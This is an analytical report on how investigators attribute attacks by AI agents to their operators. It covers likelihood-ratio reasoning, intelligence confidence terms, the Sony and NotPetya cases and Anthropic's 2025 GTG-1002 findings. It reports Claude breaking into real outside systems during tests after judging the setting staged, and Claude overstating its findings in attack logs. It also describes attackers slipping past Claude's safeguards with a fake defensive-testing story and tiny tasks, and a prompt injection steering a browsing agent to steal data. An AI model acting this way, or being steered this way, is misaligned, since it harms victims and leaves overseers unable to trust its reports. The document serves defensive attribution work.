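# Forensic evidence for tracing an AI system's hostile action to its operators

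## Was the attack ordered? The question and the kinds of evidence

Attribution means concluding who was behind an act, as police do with burglaries and intelligence agencies do with cyberattacks. An attack by an artificial intelligence (AI) system is harder to attribute because the system may have done something its operators never asked for. The victim has to find out whose system it was and, separately, whether anyone ordered the attack.

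In an invented case, the supply network of a naval base goes down one night, and the fuel pumps stop with it. Technicians find that the intruder was an AI agent, a model that uses tools to carry out many steps without a person choosing each one. Its software resembles software that a rival state has used before. By morning the rival's foreign ministry has called to say that the agent may well be theirs, but that nobody ordered it to go near the base. The victim's government can hit back, impose sanctions, ask the rival for help in shutting the agent down, or wait for more evidence. Waiting is dangerous if the attack was the opening move of a war, but so is hitting back if it was an accident.

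Such a denial can be true. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* points out that OpenAI never intended this. The same article describes operations that people probably did order, including an AI-assisted attack on Taiwan in which the suspects are linked to China. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played the US National Security Council responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Attribution emerged as one of the main things they needed to shape an international response.

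The United States and China have started to set up a channel that one government could use to tell the other that it did not order an attack. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that both governments announced the channel, intended for AI incidents, in September 2026. On November 10, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described it as a plan, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). The channel would let a government issue a denial quickly, but it would not give the other government a way to check it.

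### Three questions

The victim needs to know which system acted, who operates it, and whether the operator directed the act. The operator is the person, company or state that deploys an AI system and sets its task. An action is directed if the operator ordered it or if it falls within what the operator ordered. Otherwise it is undirected, whether it came from a malfunction, a badly set task or an aim of the system's own.

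Lin (2016) made a similar division in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, distinguishing attribution to a machine, to the person at the keyboard and to the party ultimately responsible. He noted that the search for a responsible party raises legal and political questions as well as factual ones. The US Intelligence Community's *Background to "Assessing Russian Activities and Intentions in Recent US Elections"* (2017) also describes an attribution as usually a series of judgements, one of which is whether a foreign government had a role in ordering or leading the operation.

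Tracing an attack to its source reveals less about whether it was ordered when the attacker is an AI agent than when it is a person. If investigators catch a person who spent six hours working through a naval network, they can be fairly sure that this person meant to be there. Analysts can then reason from that person up to their superiors. The National Intelligence Council reasoned this way about Russia in *Foreign Threats to the 2020 US Federal Elections* (2021). It judged that President Putin probably directed the influence operations against that election, and pointed to the involvement of senior officials who, in its view, would not act without at least his tacit approval. That inference depends on officials who know what their superior wants and fear getting it wrong. It does not apply to an agent that can find its own route to a goal, so investigators could identify the agent's operator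 beyond dispute and still know almost nothing about whether anyone ordered the attack.

"We gave no order" is also ambiguous about who "we" are. A ministry may say it honestly even though a military unit, or a contractor two levels down, gave the order. If a contractor operates the system, the victim has to ask who instructed the contractor as well as what the contractor told the agent to do.

### Rival explanations

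At least four explanations fit the attack on the base. The rival may have ordered it. The rival's agent may have attacked without orders. Someone else may have taken over the agent. Or someone else may have copied the agent, by running the same model or by imitating the traces that the rival's operations leave.

Ordinary errors can lead an AI system to attack without orders. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into outside organisations' real systems. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) recounts that Claude's instructions described the setting as a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet connected. In one incident, the model wrote in its reasoning that its next step would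 be a real attack if the internet were real, then concluded that the setting was staged and went ahead. An outside victim would have seen a competent intrusion, but not the configuration error or the reasoning that led to it.

A takeover can be equally hard to detect from outside. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a browsing agent that encounters a planted instruction on a web page and begins to steal data. The agent's operator is genuine and has an innocent stated purpose, but a third party directed the theft.

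Copying is an old tactic, known as a false flag operation. The Cipher Brief argues that the aim is often to make the public doubt the attribution, and so weaken the will to respond, more than to fool intelligence services, which have other sources. Some practitioners think states are reluctant to use it. SC Magazine's *Nation-state actors not keen on false flag cyberattacks* reported that Kevin Mandia, then head of the security company Mandiant, described avoiding false flags as one of the last playground rules that a modern nation may not want to break. This is a reason to give the copying explanation a low starting probability when the other suspects are all states, though a weaker one when criminals or small groups could download the same model.

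The four can also mix. Suppose the rival ordered its agent to spy on a shipping company, and the agent moved from there into the naval base and broke the fuel pumps. There may be recordings of the rival's order, but the damage to the base was undirected unless the order covered it. Evidence that the rival gave some order is much easier to find than evidence that it ordered the damage to the pumps.

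### The kinds of evidence

Investigators of ordinary cyberattacks begin with the intruder's techniques and malware, trace the servers that controlled the malware, and add what governments and companies know about the attacker's intent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity*. For convenience, this section sorts the evidence about AI systems, which may operate aircraft as well as computers, into five kinds.

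**Recovered hardware and software** includes crashed drones, seized computers and files that an intruder left behind. Part numbers and supplier markings can lead investigators to a manufacturer and sometimes to a buyer. Files yield indicators of compromise, which are traces such as a network address or a file hash (a short code computed from a file's contents) that let other defenders recognise the same attacker. Kuehn (2023) describes how investigators use these indicators to help determine where an operation came from. Recovered material helps show whether an attack was ordered when it contains the task itself, such as a list of target coordinates or the written instructions to an agent. Often it does not, because the model ran on a computer elsewhere. The same limit applies in nuclear forensics, where a laboratory may establish where seized uranium was made without learning who let it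 out of custody.

**Intercepted communications.** A recording of someone telling the system to strike, or of officers discussing the order, is about the most direct evidence a victim can get that the attack was ordered. Officials who sound baffled in recordings from after the attack, or who are trying to recall the system, are unlikely to have ordered it. But an operator can give an agent its task weeks ahead and then stay silent, and a government that publishes an intercept shows its rival which line it was listening to.

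**Behavioural signatures.** Human hacking groups have habits, such as a favourite tool, a fixed order of steps or a recurring mistake, and analysts match these against earlier cases. AI agents have habits too, but many come from the model, so two unconnected operators may look alike because they use the same one. Behaviour can also suggest whether an attack was ordered. An agent that goes straight to the fuel pumps and then stops seems more likely to have been told to target them than one that explores the payroll system first. The inference is weak, since a badly set task can also produce single-minded behaviour.

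**Model identity.** A model consists of its weights, which are numbers produced by training, and anyone with a copy of them can run it. Investigators may be able to identify a model by its fingerprint, a property of its weights or outputs that marks it or the model it was derived from. How much this helps depends on how people get access to the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer seeing its use, so identifying it hardly narrows the list of suspects. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and the provider can keep a session log, which records the model's inputs and outputs, their times, and the account that used it. The log may even contain the order to attack. Chocron and colleagues explain that victims cannot simply look up the session, because only the provider can see the account behind the agent, and the provider does not see what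 the agent did to the victim. They propose placing a canary, a piece of distinctive content, where the agent will read it, so that the provider can search its logs for that content.

**Operational patterns** include the timing of an attack, the choice of targets, and what else was happening at the time. An attack that begins ten minutes before the rival's ships leave port suggests planning, and so does a choice of targets that required secret knowledge of the base. The National Intelligence Council used such patterns in its work on the 2020 election, citing the consistency of themes across many Russian actors as one reason for high confidence. Analysts used to infer an intruder's time zone from their working hours, but this method is less useful for AI agents because they don't keep working hours.

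### Likelihood ratios

No single piece of this evidence settles whether the attack was ordered, so investigators need a way to weigh each piece. The standard tool is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is under one explanation than under another.

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

To turn odds into a probability, divide them by one plus themselves. Odds of 3 to 1 become 3/4, or 75%.

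Suppose "ordered" and "undirected" start out equally likely, at 50% each. Nobody has measured these rates, so the figures only illustrate the arithmetic. Investigators then prove that the model is the rival's own. Both explanations already assume this, so the proof is about as probable under one as under the other. The ratio of those two probabilities is close to 1, and the probability that the attack was ordered stays at about 50%.

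The proof does count against the explanations that involve outsiders. If all four explanations start at 25% and the proof eliminates copying, because the weights have never left the rival's possession, the other three rise to about 33% each. "Ordered" is then slightly more likely than before, but still only as likely as "undirected".

Next, suppose investigators learn that a listening post recorded command traffic to the agent shortly before the strike. Assume the post would pick up such traffic in 40% of ordered attacks and in 5% of undirected ones, where it would be routine maintenance or coincidence. The likelihood ratio is 0.40/0.05, or 8. Even odds that the attack was ordered become 8 to 1, raising the probability from 50% to 89%.

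A better-placed listening post would pick up traffic before half of all ordered attacks and 5% of undirected ones. The probability that it picks up nothing is therefore 0.5 if the rival ordered the attack and 0.95 if it did not. The ratio is about 0.53, so silence lowers the probability of an order from 50% to about 34%. This is much weaker evidence than a recording, because an operator can give an order in many ways that nobody overhears. If the post would have missed nearly all traffic, the ratio is close to 1.

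The rival state would very likely deny the attack whether or not it had ordered it, so the likelihood ratio for its denial is again close to 1, however sincere the denial sounds on the incident line. An offer to open the agent's session logs would be stronger evidence of innocence, since a guilty operator has more reason to refuse.

The conclusion depends on the starting odds. With the same likelihood ratio of 8, an adviser who gave an order only a 20% chance before the intercepted recording came in should end at 67%, while one who gave it a 50% chance should end at 89%. Two honest people can therefore disagree about the same recording, but the method at least lets them see where they disagree.

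The second is about clues that are not independent. Suppose a direction-finding station also detected a signal from the rival's command post, and this clue, taken alone, would have a ratio of 8 too. The correct multiplier for a second clue is its ratio *given that the first is already known*. If the station picked up the same transmission that the listening post recorded, it adds nothing about orders, so the multiplier is about 1 and the probability stays at 89%. Multiplying the two ratios as if the clues were independent would give 64 and a probability of over 98%. This mistake is easy to make with AI agents. An analyst might count an intruder's choice of tools, coding style and characteristic errors as three separate matches with the rival's earlier operations, when all three come from one set of weights that anybody may be running.

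### Probability words and confidence levels

Governments rarely publish odds. When US intelligence analysts state a likelihood, Intelligence Community Directive 203 requires them to use one of two sets of seven terms and strongly encourages them not to mix the sets. The current version of the directive is *Analytic Standards* (2015, with later technical amendments), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the intelligence agencies.

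| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

In these terms, the recording made an order "very likely" and the silence made it "unlikely". Dark Reading's *How to Identify a Cyber Adversary* mentions some argument over whether such words suit attribution, since the attack has already happened and somebody either ordered it or did not. The objection is not strong, because the words describe the analyst's uncertainty, which can be as large about a past event as about a future one.

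A confidence level, which is separate from a degree of likelihood, is an analyst's rating of how well the evidence supports a judgement: low, moderate or high. To avoid confusion, ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. Directive 203 does not define the three confidence levels, and NIU (2024), a paper from the US National Intelligence University, attributes years of inconsistent use to that omission.

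The National Intelligence Council defines confidence levels at the back of its 2021 assessment. High confidence generally means sound argument and good, consistent reporting from multiple sources, with few gaps or assumptions and little potential for deception. Moderate confidence generally means the information is credible and plausible but lacks the quality or corroboration needed for high confidence. Low confidence generally means the information is fragmentary, dated or poorly corroborated, or that its credibility or sources are in doubt. The Council adds that a high-confidence judgement may still be wrong.

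The same assessment shows how confidence differs from probability. It says that foreign cybercriminals "probably" did not work to interfere in the election on behalf of a state, and it gives this judgement low confidence. "Probably" means that no state direction was the likelier explanation, at 55–80% on the directive's scale, while low confidence means that the evidence for this judgement was thin. In the US assessment of the 2016 election, the CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA) agreed that Putin had aspired to help one candidate, but the CIA and the FBI had high confidence in that judgement and the NSA had moderate confidence.

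The two scales are not wholly separate, though, because poor evidence should pull the probability towards the middle. NIU gives an invented example of a nonsensical pairing, in which analysts say Sylvania "almost certainly" will invade Freedonia tomorrow but have low confidence in this. In the listening-post example, suppose a third party would plant fake command traffic in one out of ten cases where there was no real traffic to find. The post would then record traffic in 46% of ordered attacks and 14.5% of undirected ones. The ratio would drop from 8 to about 3, and the probability of an order would drop from 89% to 76%. The confidence level would then express only how far that 76% might move once somebody checks the recording.

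Officials do not always keep to the directive's scale, which stops at 99 percent, when they speak in public. According to SC Magazine, Rob Joyce, then the NSA's director of cybersecurity, told a conference that confidence is "100 percent" when the White House announces from the podium that a country carried out an attack.

In the naval base case, a careful assessment would give each of the three questions its own likelihood and confidence level. It might read: "The agent was almost certainly the rival's. We have high confidence in this judgement. There is a roughly even chance that the rival ordered the attack. We have low confidence in this judgement." A minister who hears only that the agencies have high confidence the rival was behind the attack may conclude that the rival ordered it, when the high confidence applies only to who operated the agent.

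## Cyber attribution before AI agents: Sony Pictures in 2014 and NotPetya in 2017

Governments had been attributing cyberattacks for years before AI agents began to carry them out, and two cases have left an unusually long public record. In 2014 hackers wrecked the computer network of the film studio Sony Pictures, and the US government blamed North Korea. In 2017 NotPetya, a worm (a program that copies itself between computers), crippled companies around the world, and the US and British governments blamed the Russian military. People planned and ran both attacks, so investigators could use evidence of human habits and mistakes that an AI agent might not leave.

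### From "how" to "who" and "why"

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) divides an investigation into three layers. On the tactical layer, technicians work out how the intruders got in and what their code does. On the operational layer, analysts combine the technical findings with other intelligence and the political background to form competing explanations of what kind of operation it was. On the strategic layer, senior analysts and officials decide who was responsible and why they did it. An investigation can begin on any layer, since a spy's tip may arrive before a technician notices anything wrong.

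Uncertainty tends to grow as the questions become more political. Investigators can often determine how an intruder got in from files on the victim's machines, but they have to rely on hypotheses and judgement to work out the motive. Rid and Buchanan remark that malware code rarely reveals motivation, so even a team that analyses it line by line may not learn why somebody used it.

Investigators can also use sources other than digital traces, such as intercepted calls or emails among the people who ordered the operation. Rid and Buchanan use an intelligence term, "aperture", for the range of sources that investigators can bring to a case. They give the example of Moonlight Maze, a series of intrusions into US government and university computers discovered in 1998. Investigators started from the digital traces, then added intercepts, human informants and even old overhead photographs of suspect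 buildings, to see whether anyone had recently installed communications equipment. The combined evidence let them attribute the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. Private companies usually can't draw on as many sources, so Rid and Buchanan think that only states can attribute the most sophisticated operations with high certainty.

They also warn that attribution done in less time will be worse, and that political events in a crisis may outpace the investigation.

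### Sony Pictures: the first 25 days

On November 21, 2014, Sony executives received an email demanding money. Three days later, employees who logged in found a message from a group calling itself the Guardians of Peace. Sony took between 7,500 and 8,000 workstations off the internet to contain the damage, but the attackers' malware still disabled thousands of computers. The group also published unreleased films and internal files. Sony was about to release *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to assassinate the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un. North Korea had complained about the film for months, including in a letter to the US National Security Council that October.

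The FBI blamed the North Korean government on December 19, 25 days after the attack became visible. In the Justice Department's *Update in Sony Investigation*, it gave three grounds:

- **Code.** The malware that deleted Sony's data resembled malware that the FBI knew North Korean hackers had developed, including in specific lines of code, encryption algorithms and deletion methods.
- **Infrastructure.** Internet addresses associated with North Korea had communicated with addresses written into the malware.
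- **Tools.** The attackers' tools resembled those used against South Korean banks and media companies in March 2013, an attack that the FBI also blamed on North Korea.

Each ground is a comparison with something the US government had already attributed to North Korea, and the FBI did not set out the evidence for those earlier attributions. If they were wrong, the Sony attribution could be wrong too. The matches in code and tools are also not independent clues, since a single group reusing its own software would produce both. A match in code is stronger evidence when the code is rare. Rid and Buchanan note that hackers share some modules so widely that the modules hardly help to identify anyone, while the code behind Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, was so unusual that researchers could confidently link it to another program by the same developers.

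The FBI added that it had further evidence, which it could not publish without exposing its sources and methods. CIO's *Inside North Korea's network, NSA saw signs of Sony attack* describes widespread scepticism among security experts who considered the evidence circumstantial. Some suspected a disgruntled former employee, and others an outside group imitating North Korean hackers. The security company Norse ruled out North Korea "unequivocally" and pointed to a small group that included former Sony staff. The attackers' early messages looked like ordinary extortion, since they demanded compensation and did not mention the film. The first message telling Sony to stop showing "the movie of terrorism" came on December 8.

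North Korea denied responsibility, but a spokesperson suggested that the attack might be a "righteous deed" by its supporters and sympathisers, implying that they had acted without orders. The FBI's three grounds were evidence against unconnected sympathisers, who would have had trouble obtaining North Korean malware and infrastructure. They were much weaker evidence against a North Korean unit having acted on its own initiative.

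In January 2015 the FBI's director, James Comey, tried to answer the critics at a conference at Fordham University. He said the hackers had been "sloppy" and had sometimes connected directly, exposing internet addresses that only North Koreans used. Sceptics replied that a competent impostor could fake this evidence. At the same conference Admiral Michael Rogers, the director of the NSA, said he had reviewed the classified data and had "high confidence" that North Korea had ordered the attack.

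### What secret access contributed

Much of that classified data probably came from inside North Korea's own networks. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Tracking the hacker trail from North Korea to Sony*, a reprint of a New York Times article from that January, reports that in 2010 the NSA began breaking into the Chinese networks that connect North Korea to the outside world, and then into North Korean systems, with help from South Korea and other allies. The agency planted software to monitor the computers that North Korea's hackers used. Anonymous officials and experts called this evidence critical in persuading President Obama to accuse North Korea of ordering the attack. James Lewis, a cyberwarfare specialist at a Washington think tank, inferred from the speed and certainty of the accusation alone that there was "some kind of inside view".

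James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, said that Kim Yong Chol, the general in charge of North Korea's main intelligence service, had been responsible for overseeing the attack. Secret sources may also account for this claim, since the published evidence, such as malware comparisons, could not support it.

The 25-day figure is therefore a misleading guide to how fast a state can attribute an attack, because the NSA had been laying the groundwork for four years. A government without the NSA's access would at best have had the FBI's three published grounds after 25 days, and would have had to decide whether they were enough to attribute the attack.

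Even this access did not give the United States a useful warning. Two officials told the newspaper that when the hackers sent Sony the first phishing emails in September, which trick recipients into running malware, the NSA should have been able to see them. But the emails looked unremarkable. Investigators learned only later that the hackers had stolen a system administrator's credentials and spent about two months mapping Sony's network. In early November, Clapper had dinner with Kim Yong Chol in Pyongyang while on a mission to free two American prisoners, and did not bring up Sony.

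Secrecy also made the attribution harder to believe. Officials seem to have been least willing to show their best evidence that North Korea had ordered the attack. Rid and Buchanan argue that governments should publish more than they are inclined to, partly because details make an attribution more credible and let outsiders test and improve it.

### The complaint against Park Jin Hyok

The public got a much fuller account in 2018, when US prosecutors charged Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer. They filed the complaint on June 8, 1,292 days after the attack became visible, and unsealed it on September 6. The Justice Department's *United States of America v. Park Jin Hyok* (2018), by the FBI agent Nathan Shields, draws on about 1,000 email and social media accounts that investigators searched under roughly 100 warrants, and on about 85 formal requests to foreign countries.

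Shields could show that the hackers had probably got in through a phishing email from September 25, 2014, which investigators found on one employee's hard drive. The email linked to malware that contained a Chinese internet address, and Sony's systems began contacting that address the next day. Shields could not reconstruct everything the hackers did afterwards, because their malware had overwritten the records that show where files are stored on a disk.

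Investigators traced the attack to Park through ordinary online accounts. On September 22, someone using a North Korean internet address scanned one of Sony's web servers. That same month, a Facebook user called "Andoson David" posted links to supposed nude photos of celebrities on the pages of actors in *The Interview*. The links led to malware on a hijacked server in the United States, and in December the attackers used the same server to send an email with a link to Sony's stolen data. "Andoson David" had registered with a Gmail account under the name "Kim Hyon Woo", probably an alias, and the account's calendar was set to Pyongyang time. The Gmail user had shared an encrypted online archive with only one other account, which Park had used under his own name while working in China for a company called Chosun Expo. According to the Justice Department's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer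 Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks*, Chosun Expo was a government front company affiliated with a unit of North Korean military intelligence.

Some links in this case are weak on their own. For example, the image that appeared on Sony's screens was created in North Korea's time zone, which South Korea and Japan share. The case is persuasive because it has so many links and some date from years before the attack. The "Kim Hyon Woo" accounts went back to 2007, and the user of one had read an article that seemed to be about North Korean food rationing. An impostor would have had to start building this false identity seven years before the film came out. The phishing email also makes a former employee a less plausible culprit, though it does not rule out inside help.

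An AI agent has no old email accounts or personal reading habits. The people who deploy it may leave such traces, but investigators would still have to connect those people to the agent.

Shields inferred from general conditions in North Korea that the regime had probably sanctioned the use of the accounts. Only elites, government bodies, some students and foreign visitors have open access to the internet there, and they expect the authorities to watch what they do. This makes freelance hacking from Pyongyang unlikely, but it does not show who chose Sony as a target, or whether anyone senior approved the destruction of its computers as well as the theft of its data. Shields did not claim that Park was the only person using the accounts, and no court has tested the charges. A later indictment, the Justice Department's *United States of America v. Jon Chang Hyok*, charged Park and two other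 men.

### NotPetya

NotPetya began to spread on June 27, 2017. The attackers had broken into the company behind M.E.Doc, accounting and tax software that many Ukrainian businesses used, and delivered the worm through the program's update system. Once inside a network, NotPetya stole passwords and exploited flaws in Windows to reach other machines. It displayed a ransom demand, but victims could not recover their files by paying, so money was probably not the aim.

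A multinational company with an office in Ukraine could lose computers on several continents to NotPetya because its offices shared a network. The Maritime Executive's *Six Russian GRU Agents Indicted in Connection With NotPetya Attack* describes the worm spreading "uncontrolled" to dozens of unrelated companies, including the shipping line Maersk and the parcel carrier TNT Express. Estimates of the worldwide cost reach $10 billion, according to CyberScoop's *US charges Russian GRU officers for NotPetya, other major hacks*.

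The British and US governments publicly blamed the Russian military for NotPetya on February 15, 2018. On October 15, 2020, a US grand jury indicted six officers of Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The Justice Department's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection With Worldwide Deployment* puts the losses of three of the victims at nearly $1 billion. The indictment also tied NotPetya to the unit's other attacks. Fry and Rebo (2020), in *Summary*, describe a series from November 2015 to October 2019, some of which caused blackouts.

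| | Sony Pictures | NotPetya |
|---|---|---|
| Attack becomes visible | November 24, 2014 | June 27, 2017 |
| US government names a state | December 19, 2014 (25 days) | February 15, 2018 (233 days) |
| Prosecutors obtain or file charges | June 8, 2018 (1,292 days) | October 15, 2020 (1,206 days) |
| Charges become public | September 6, 2018 (1,382 days) | October 19, 2020 (1,210 days) |

These are the dates on which governments announced their conclusions, which they may have reached much earlier. In the Sony case, a White House official told the New York Times that working out how to respond had been a lot harder than identifying the source. Egloff, in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, treats the timing of an announcement as a political decision. He finds that states have become better at attribution, though it remains tedious. The US government therefore needed at most 233 days to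 identify the Russian military as the source of NotPetya, and possibly far fewer.

### Did Russia intend the worldwide damage?

The public evidence that the GRU released NotPetya is much stronger than the evidence that it meant to cripple a Danish shipping line. Rid and Buchanan had already pointed out that the damage a cyberattack does can differ from the damage the attacker intended. In their example, a small power cut could be a warning shot, a failed attempt at something much bigger, or an accident caused by an attacker exploring a network it did not understand.

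Several facts suggest that Ukraine was the real target. The attackers got in through Ukrainian tax software, which would be an odd choice for a worldwide attack. NotPetya also hit Russian companies, including the state oil company Rosneft. According to the indictment, as reported in *Justice Department Charges Six Russian GRU Officers for Widespread Hacking Efforts* (Marañon, 2020), the GRU officers' aims included supporting Russia's efforts in Ukraine and Georgia. Damage to a shipping line would have served that aim only indirectly.

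On the other hand, NotPetya's creators built it to spread without further instructions, and they must have known that foreign companies operate in Ukraine. They may have wanted to frighten those companies away. They could have tried to limit the damage, as Stuxnet's creators did. Stuxnet checked that it had reached the right target before doing harm, and Richard Clarke, a former White House official, thought the code felt as if a team of Washington lawyers had overseen it.

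The worm's spread is weak evidence for choosing between these views, with a likelihood ratio close to 1, because a worm of this kind would probably have escaped Ukraine whether or not its developers wanted it to. The damage to Russian companies is some evidence against a plan to hit the whole world, though planners who cared little about that damage might have accepted it.

US officials chose words that fit either view. In February 2018 the White House called the attack reckless and indiscriminate. When prosecutors announced the charges in 2020, a statement quoted in Vumetric's *US indicts Russian GRU 'Sandworm' hackers for NotPetya, worldwide attacks* (2020) accused Russia of "wantonly causing unprecedented damage to pursue small tactical advantages". A government can accuse Russia of not caring who got hurt without knowing whether anyone in Moscow wanted Maersk's computers to fail.

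The GRU most plausibly ordered an attack on Ukraine and either did not foresee how far the worm would spread or did not care. If so, the attack on Ukraine was a directed action, but the damage elsewhere is harder to classify. The classification depends on whether the order was to hit Ukraine or to release a worm that would infect whatever it could reach. The wording of the order might settle this, as might a recording of the officers discussing the first reports from Denmark, but more analysis of the code is unlikely to.

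## AI agents used by human attackers: the 2025 Claude Code campaign and exploit_agent

Attackers now use AI agents for much of the work that people did in the Sony and NotPetya attacks. *AI Hacking Incidents*, a public database of reported cyberattacks in which the attackers used AI or are credibly suspected of using it, had 289 entries on November 17, 2026. The AI assisted a person in 197 of them, worked semi-autonomously in 67, and ran on its own in 25. The last two groups account for none of the 27 entries for 2024, 13 of the 80 for 2025, and 79 of the 177 for 2026. Some of that rise may only reflect closer attention, since the database counts published reports.

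The database also grades the evidence that attackers used AI. It lists 146 entries as "confirmed", meaning that the model's provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator stated that the attackers used AI and had evidence such as provider records or recovered prompts. Another 110 are "strong", where a credible security firm or agency inferred the use of AI from evidence such as code style. The remaining 33 are "suspected". The grades don't cover attribution, so an attack can be "confirmed" even if nobody knows who ran it. Only 57 entries have two or more independent publishers, and for most of the others outsiders have to rely on one organisation's account.

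In the two operations below, people directed the agents. Anthropic could see this in its own records of what the attackers asked its model to do. Google had to work from a server that the attackers had left exposed to the internet.

### The campaign that Anthropic detected

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its coding agent. Over the next ten days it worked out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it found them, and contacted the authorities and affected organisations. The attackers had targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into a handful. Anthropic made the case public on November 13 in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which calls the group GTG-1002.

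Anthropic makes three claims about the 2025 campaign, each of which needs its own evidence: that Claude did most of the work, that people directed Claude, and that the Chinese state sponsored those people.

The attackers built a program that split each intrusion into small tasks, passed them to several copies of Claude and tracked the results. Claude mapped the targets' networks, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by intelligence value. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

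Anthropic's evidence of automation is the rate and volume of the requests. At the peak, the attackers' accounts sent thousands of requests, often several per second, which is faster than a person could type them. Claude also took in far more data than it wrote out, which suggests that it was analysing stolen material rather than explaining things to a person. Anthropic's announcement first gave the rate as thousands of requests per second, and the company corrected it the day after publication.

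Even at the corrected rate, a person could not have written each request. But the rate is not evidence of how many of the decisions Claude made, since an ordinary program can also send several requests a second, and the attackers had written some of the logic into their framework. The session contents could settle this, but Anthropic did not publish them. It also did not explain how it measured the 80 to 90%, which it calls a share of tactical work in the full report and a share of the campaign in the announcement. It seems safe to conclude that Claude did a great deal of the work, but not to rely on the exact figure.

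Session logs are also an unreliable record of what happened to the victims, because Claude often overstated its findings. It claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check its results. An investigator reading the logs would have to do the same, preferably with the victim's help, because only the victim's own systems could show whether a reported break-in had happened.

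### Where people made the decisions

According to Anthropic, people stepped in only briefly, at perhaps four to six critical points in each intrusion campaign. The full report describes what they did at these points and gives example timings for two of them.

| Stage | Claude's part | The human part |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Began scanning once it had a target | Chose the target |
| Breaking in | 1–4 hours finding a weakness, preparing an attack and carrying it out | 2–10 minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack |
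| Moving through the network | Collected and tested credentials | Reviewed the credentials and authorised access to especially sensitive systems |
| Taking data | 2–6 hours searching a database and sorting its contents | 5–20 minutes reviewing the results and approving what to take |

In the two timed examples, people account for about 1% to 14% of the total time. But people picked the targets and approved the step from finding a weakness to using it. Those decisions make the intrusions directed actions, even if Claude had done 99% of the work. Similarly, a police chief who picks a house and signs the order to raid it has directed the raid, even if she takes no part in carrying it out.

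An approval of the break-in in the agent's log is strong evidence that a person directed it, provided that the approval really came from a person. If the agent had strayed from its task and broken into a company by itself, its log would be very unlikely to contain a person's approval beforehand. It might instead contain a surprised message from the operator, or no message at all.

The attackers' false cover story is also evidence that they knew what they wanted Claude to do, because they invented it to get past the model's safeguards. They posed as employees of legitimate cybersecurity firms and told Claude that it was helping with defensive testing. They also made each task small enough to look harmless by itself. An investigator who read the requests one at a time might have taken them for authorised testing, and the logs are unlikely to contain an entry that plainly orders a theft.

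GTG-1002 misled Claude on purpose, but in the test runs that Anthropic reviewed in 2026, a configuration error helped to mislead it in a similar way. A victim might not be able to tell from the agent's behaviour which had happened. The operator's side of the conversation shows the difference, and Anthropic could read it in both cases because it ran the model.

Claude took some actions between approvals. In the database example, it created a hidden account for later access and downloaded the results before anyone reviewed them. The attackers probably directed these actions too, because they had told Claude to extract data from that company's systems, but this is a judgement about what their order covered.

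The attackers' framework managed the move from one phase to the next, and Anthropic did not explain how it distinguished a person's approval from a message that the framework sent automatically. Irregular pauses and changes in wording might have indicated that a person was writing. If some approvals were automatic, people still directed the campaign by choosing its targets, but the evidence that they approved each break-in would be weaker.

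### The attribution to China

The full report states without qualification that GTG-1002 was a Chinese state-sponsored group. The announcement gives the same conclusion with "high confidence". Neither document gives reasons for the attribution.

The GTG-1002 attackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools made for security testing, so a match in code or tools would have shown little about who they were. Their accounts may have revealed more, because a provider might have payment details, sign-up information, network addresses and times of use, any of which could point to a country. The FBI named its grounds in the Sony case, but Anthropic has not said which of these records it had or whether a government helped it. It also did not define "high confidence", so the phrase may not mean what it does in a US intelligence assessment.

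Some of the published details fit an intelligence service. The attackers chose targets that a spy would choose and had Claude sort the data by intelligence value. Anthropic also has evidence suggesting that they handed their access to other teams for longer operations. Ordinary fraudsters are less likely to do these things, but other states' intelligence services are about as likely to do them as China's. The details also don't show whether officials ordered this campaign or merely supported a group that chose its own targets.

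Anthropic writes that the framework reached a scale typical of nation-state campaigns, but it also warns that less experienced and less well-funded groups may now be able to mount similar attacks. If that warning is right, the scale of an attack is weaker evidence of who was behind it than it used to be.

The most common complaint was that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise. Murray (2025), a researcher at the University of Melbourne, pointed out in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that other organisations therefore could not check whether the same group had attacked them. By contrast, Murray wrote, the US cybersecurity agency and its foreign partners had included detailed indicators in a recent publication on Chinese state-sponsored espionage.

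Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly on this point. It had already said that it notified the authorities and industry partners and shared information with affected organisations where appropriate, so some defenders may have received indicators privately. A commenter on the blog post Schneier (2025), *AI as Cyberattacker*, raised a possible defence by asking whether defenders really needed indicators, given that the attackers used open-source tools. File hashes of such tools would trigger alerts whenever a legitimate tester used them. The defence is much weaker for the attackers' network addresses, which would have pointed to this campaign in particular.

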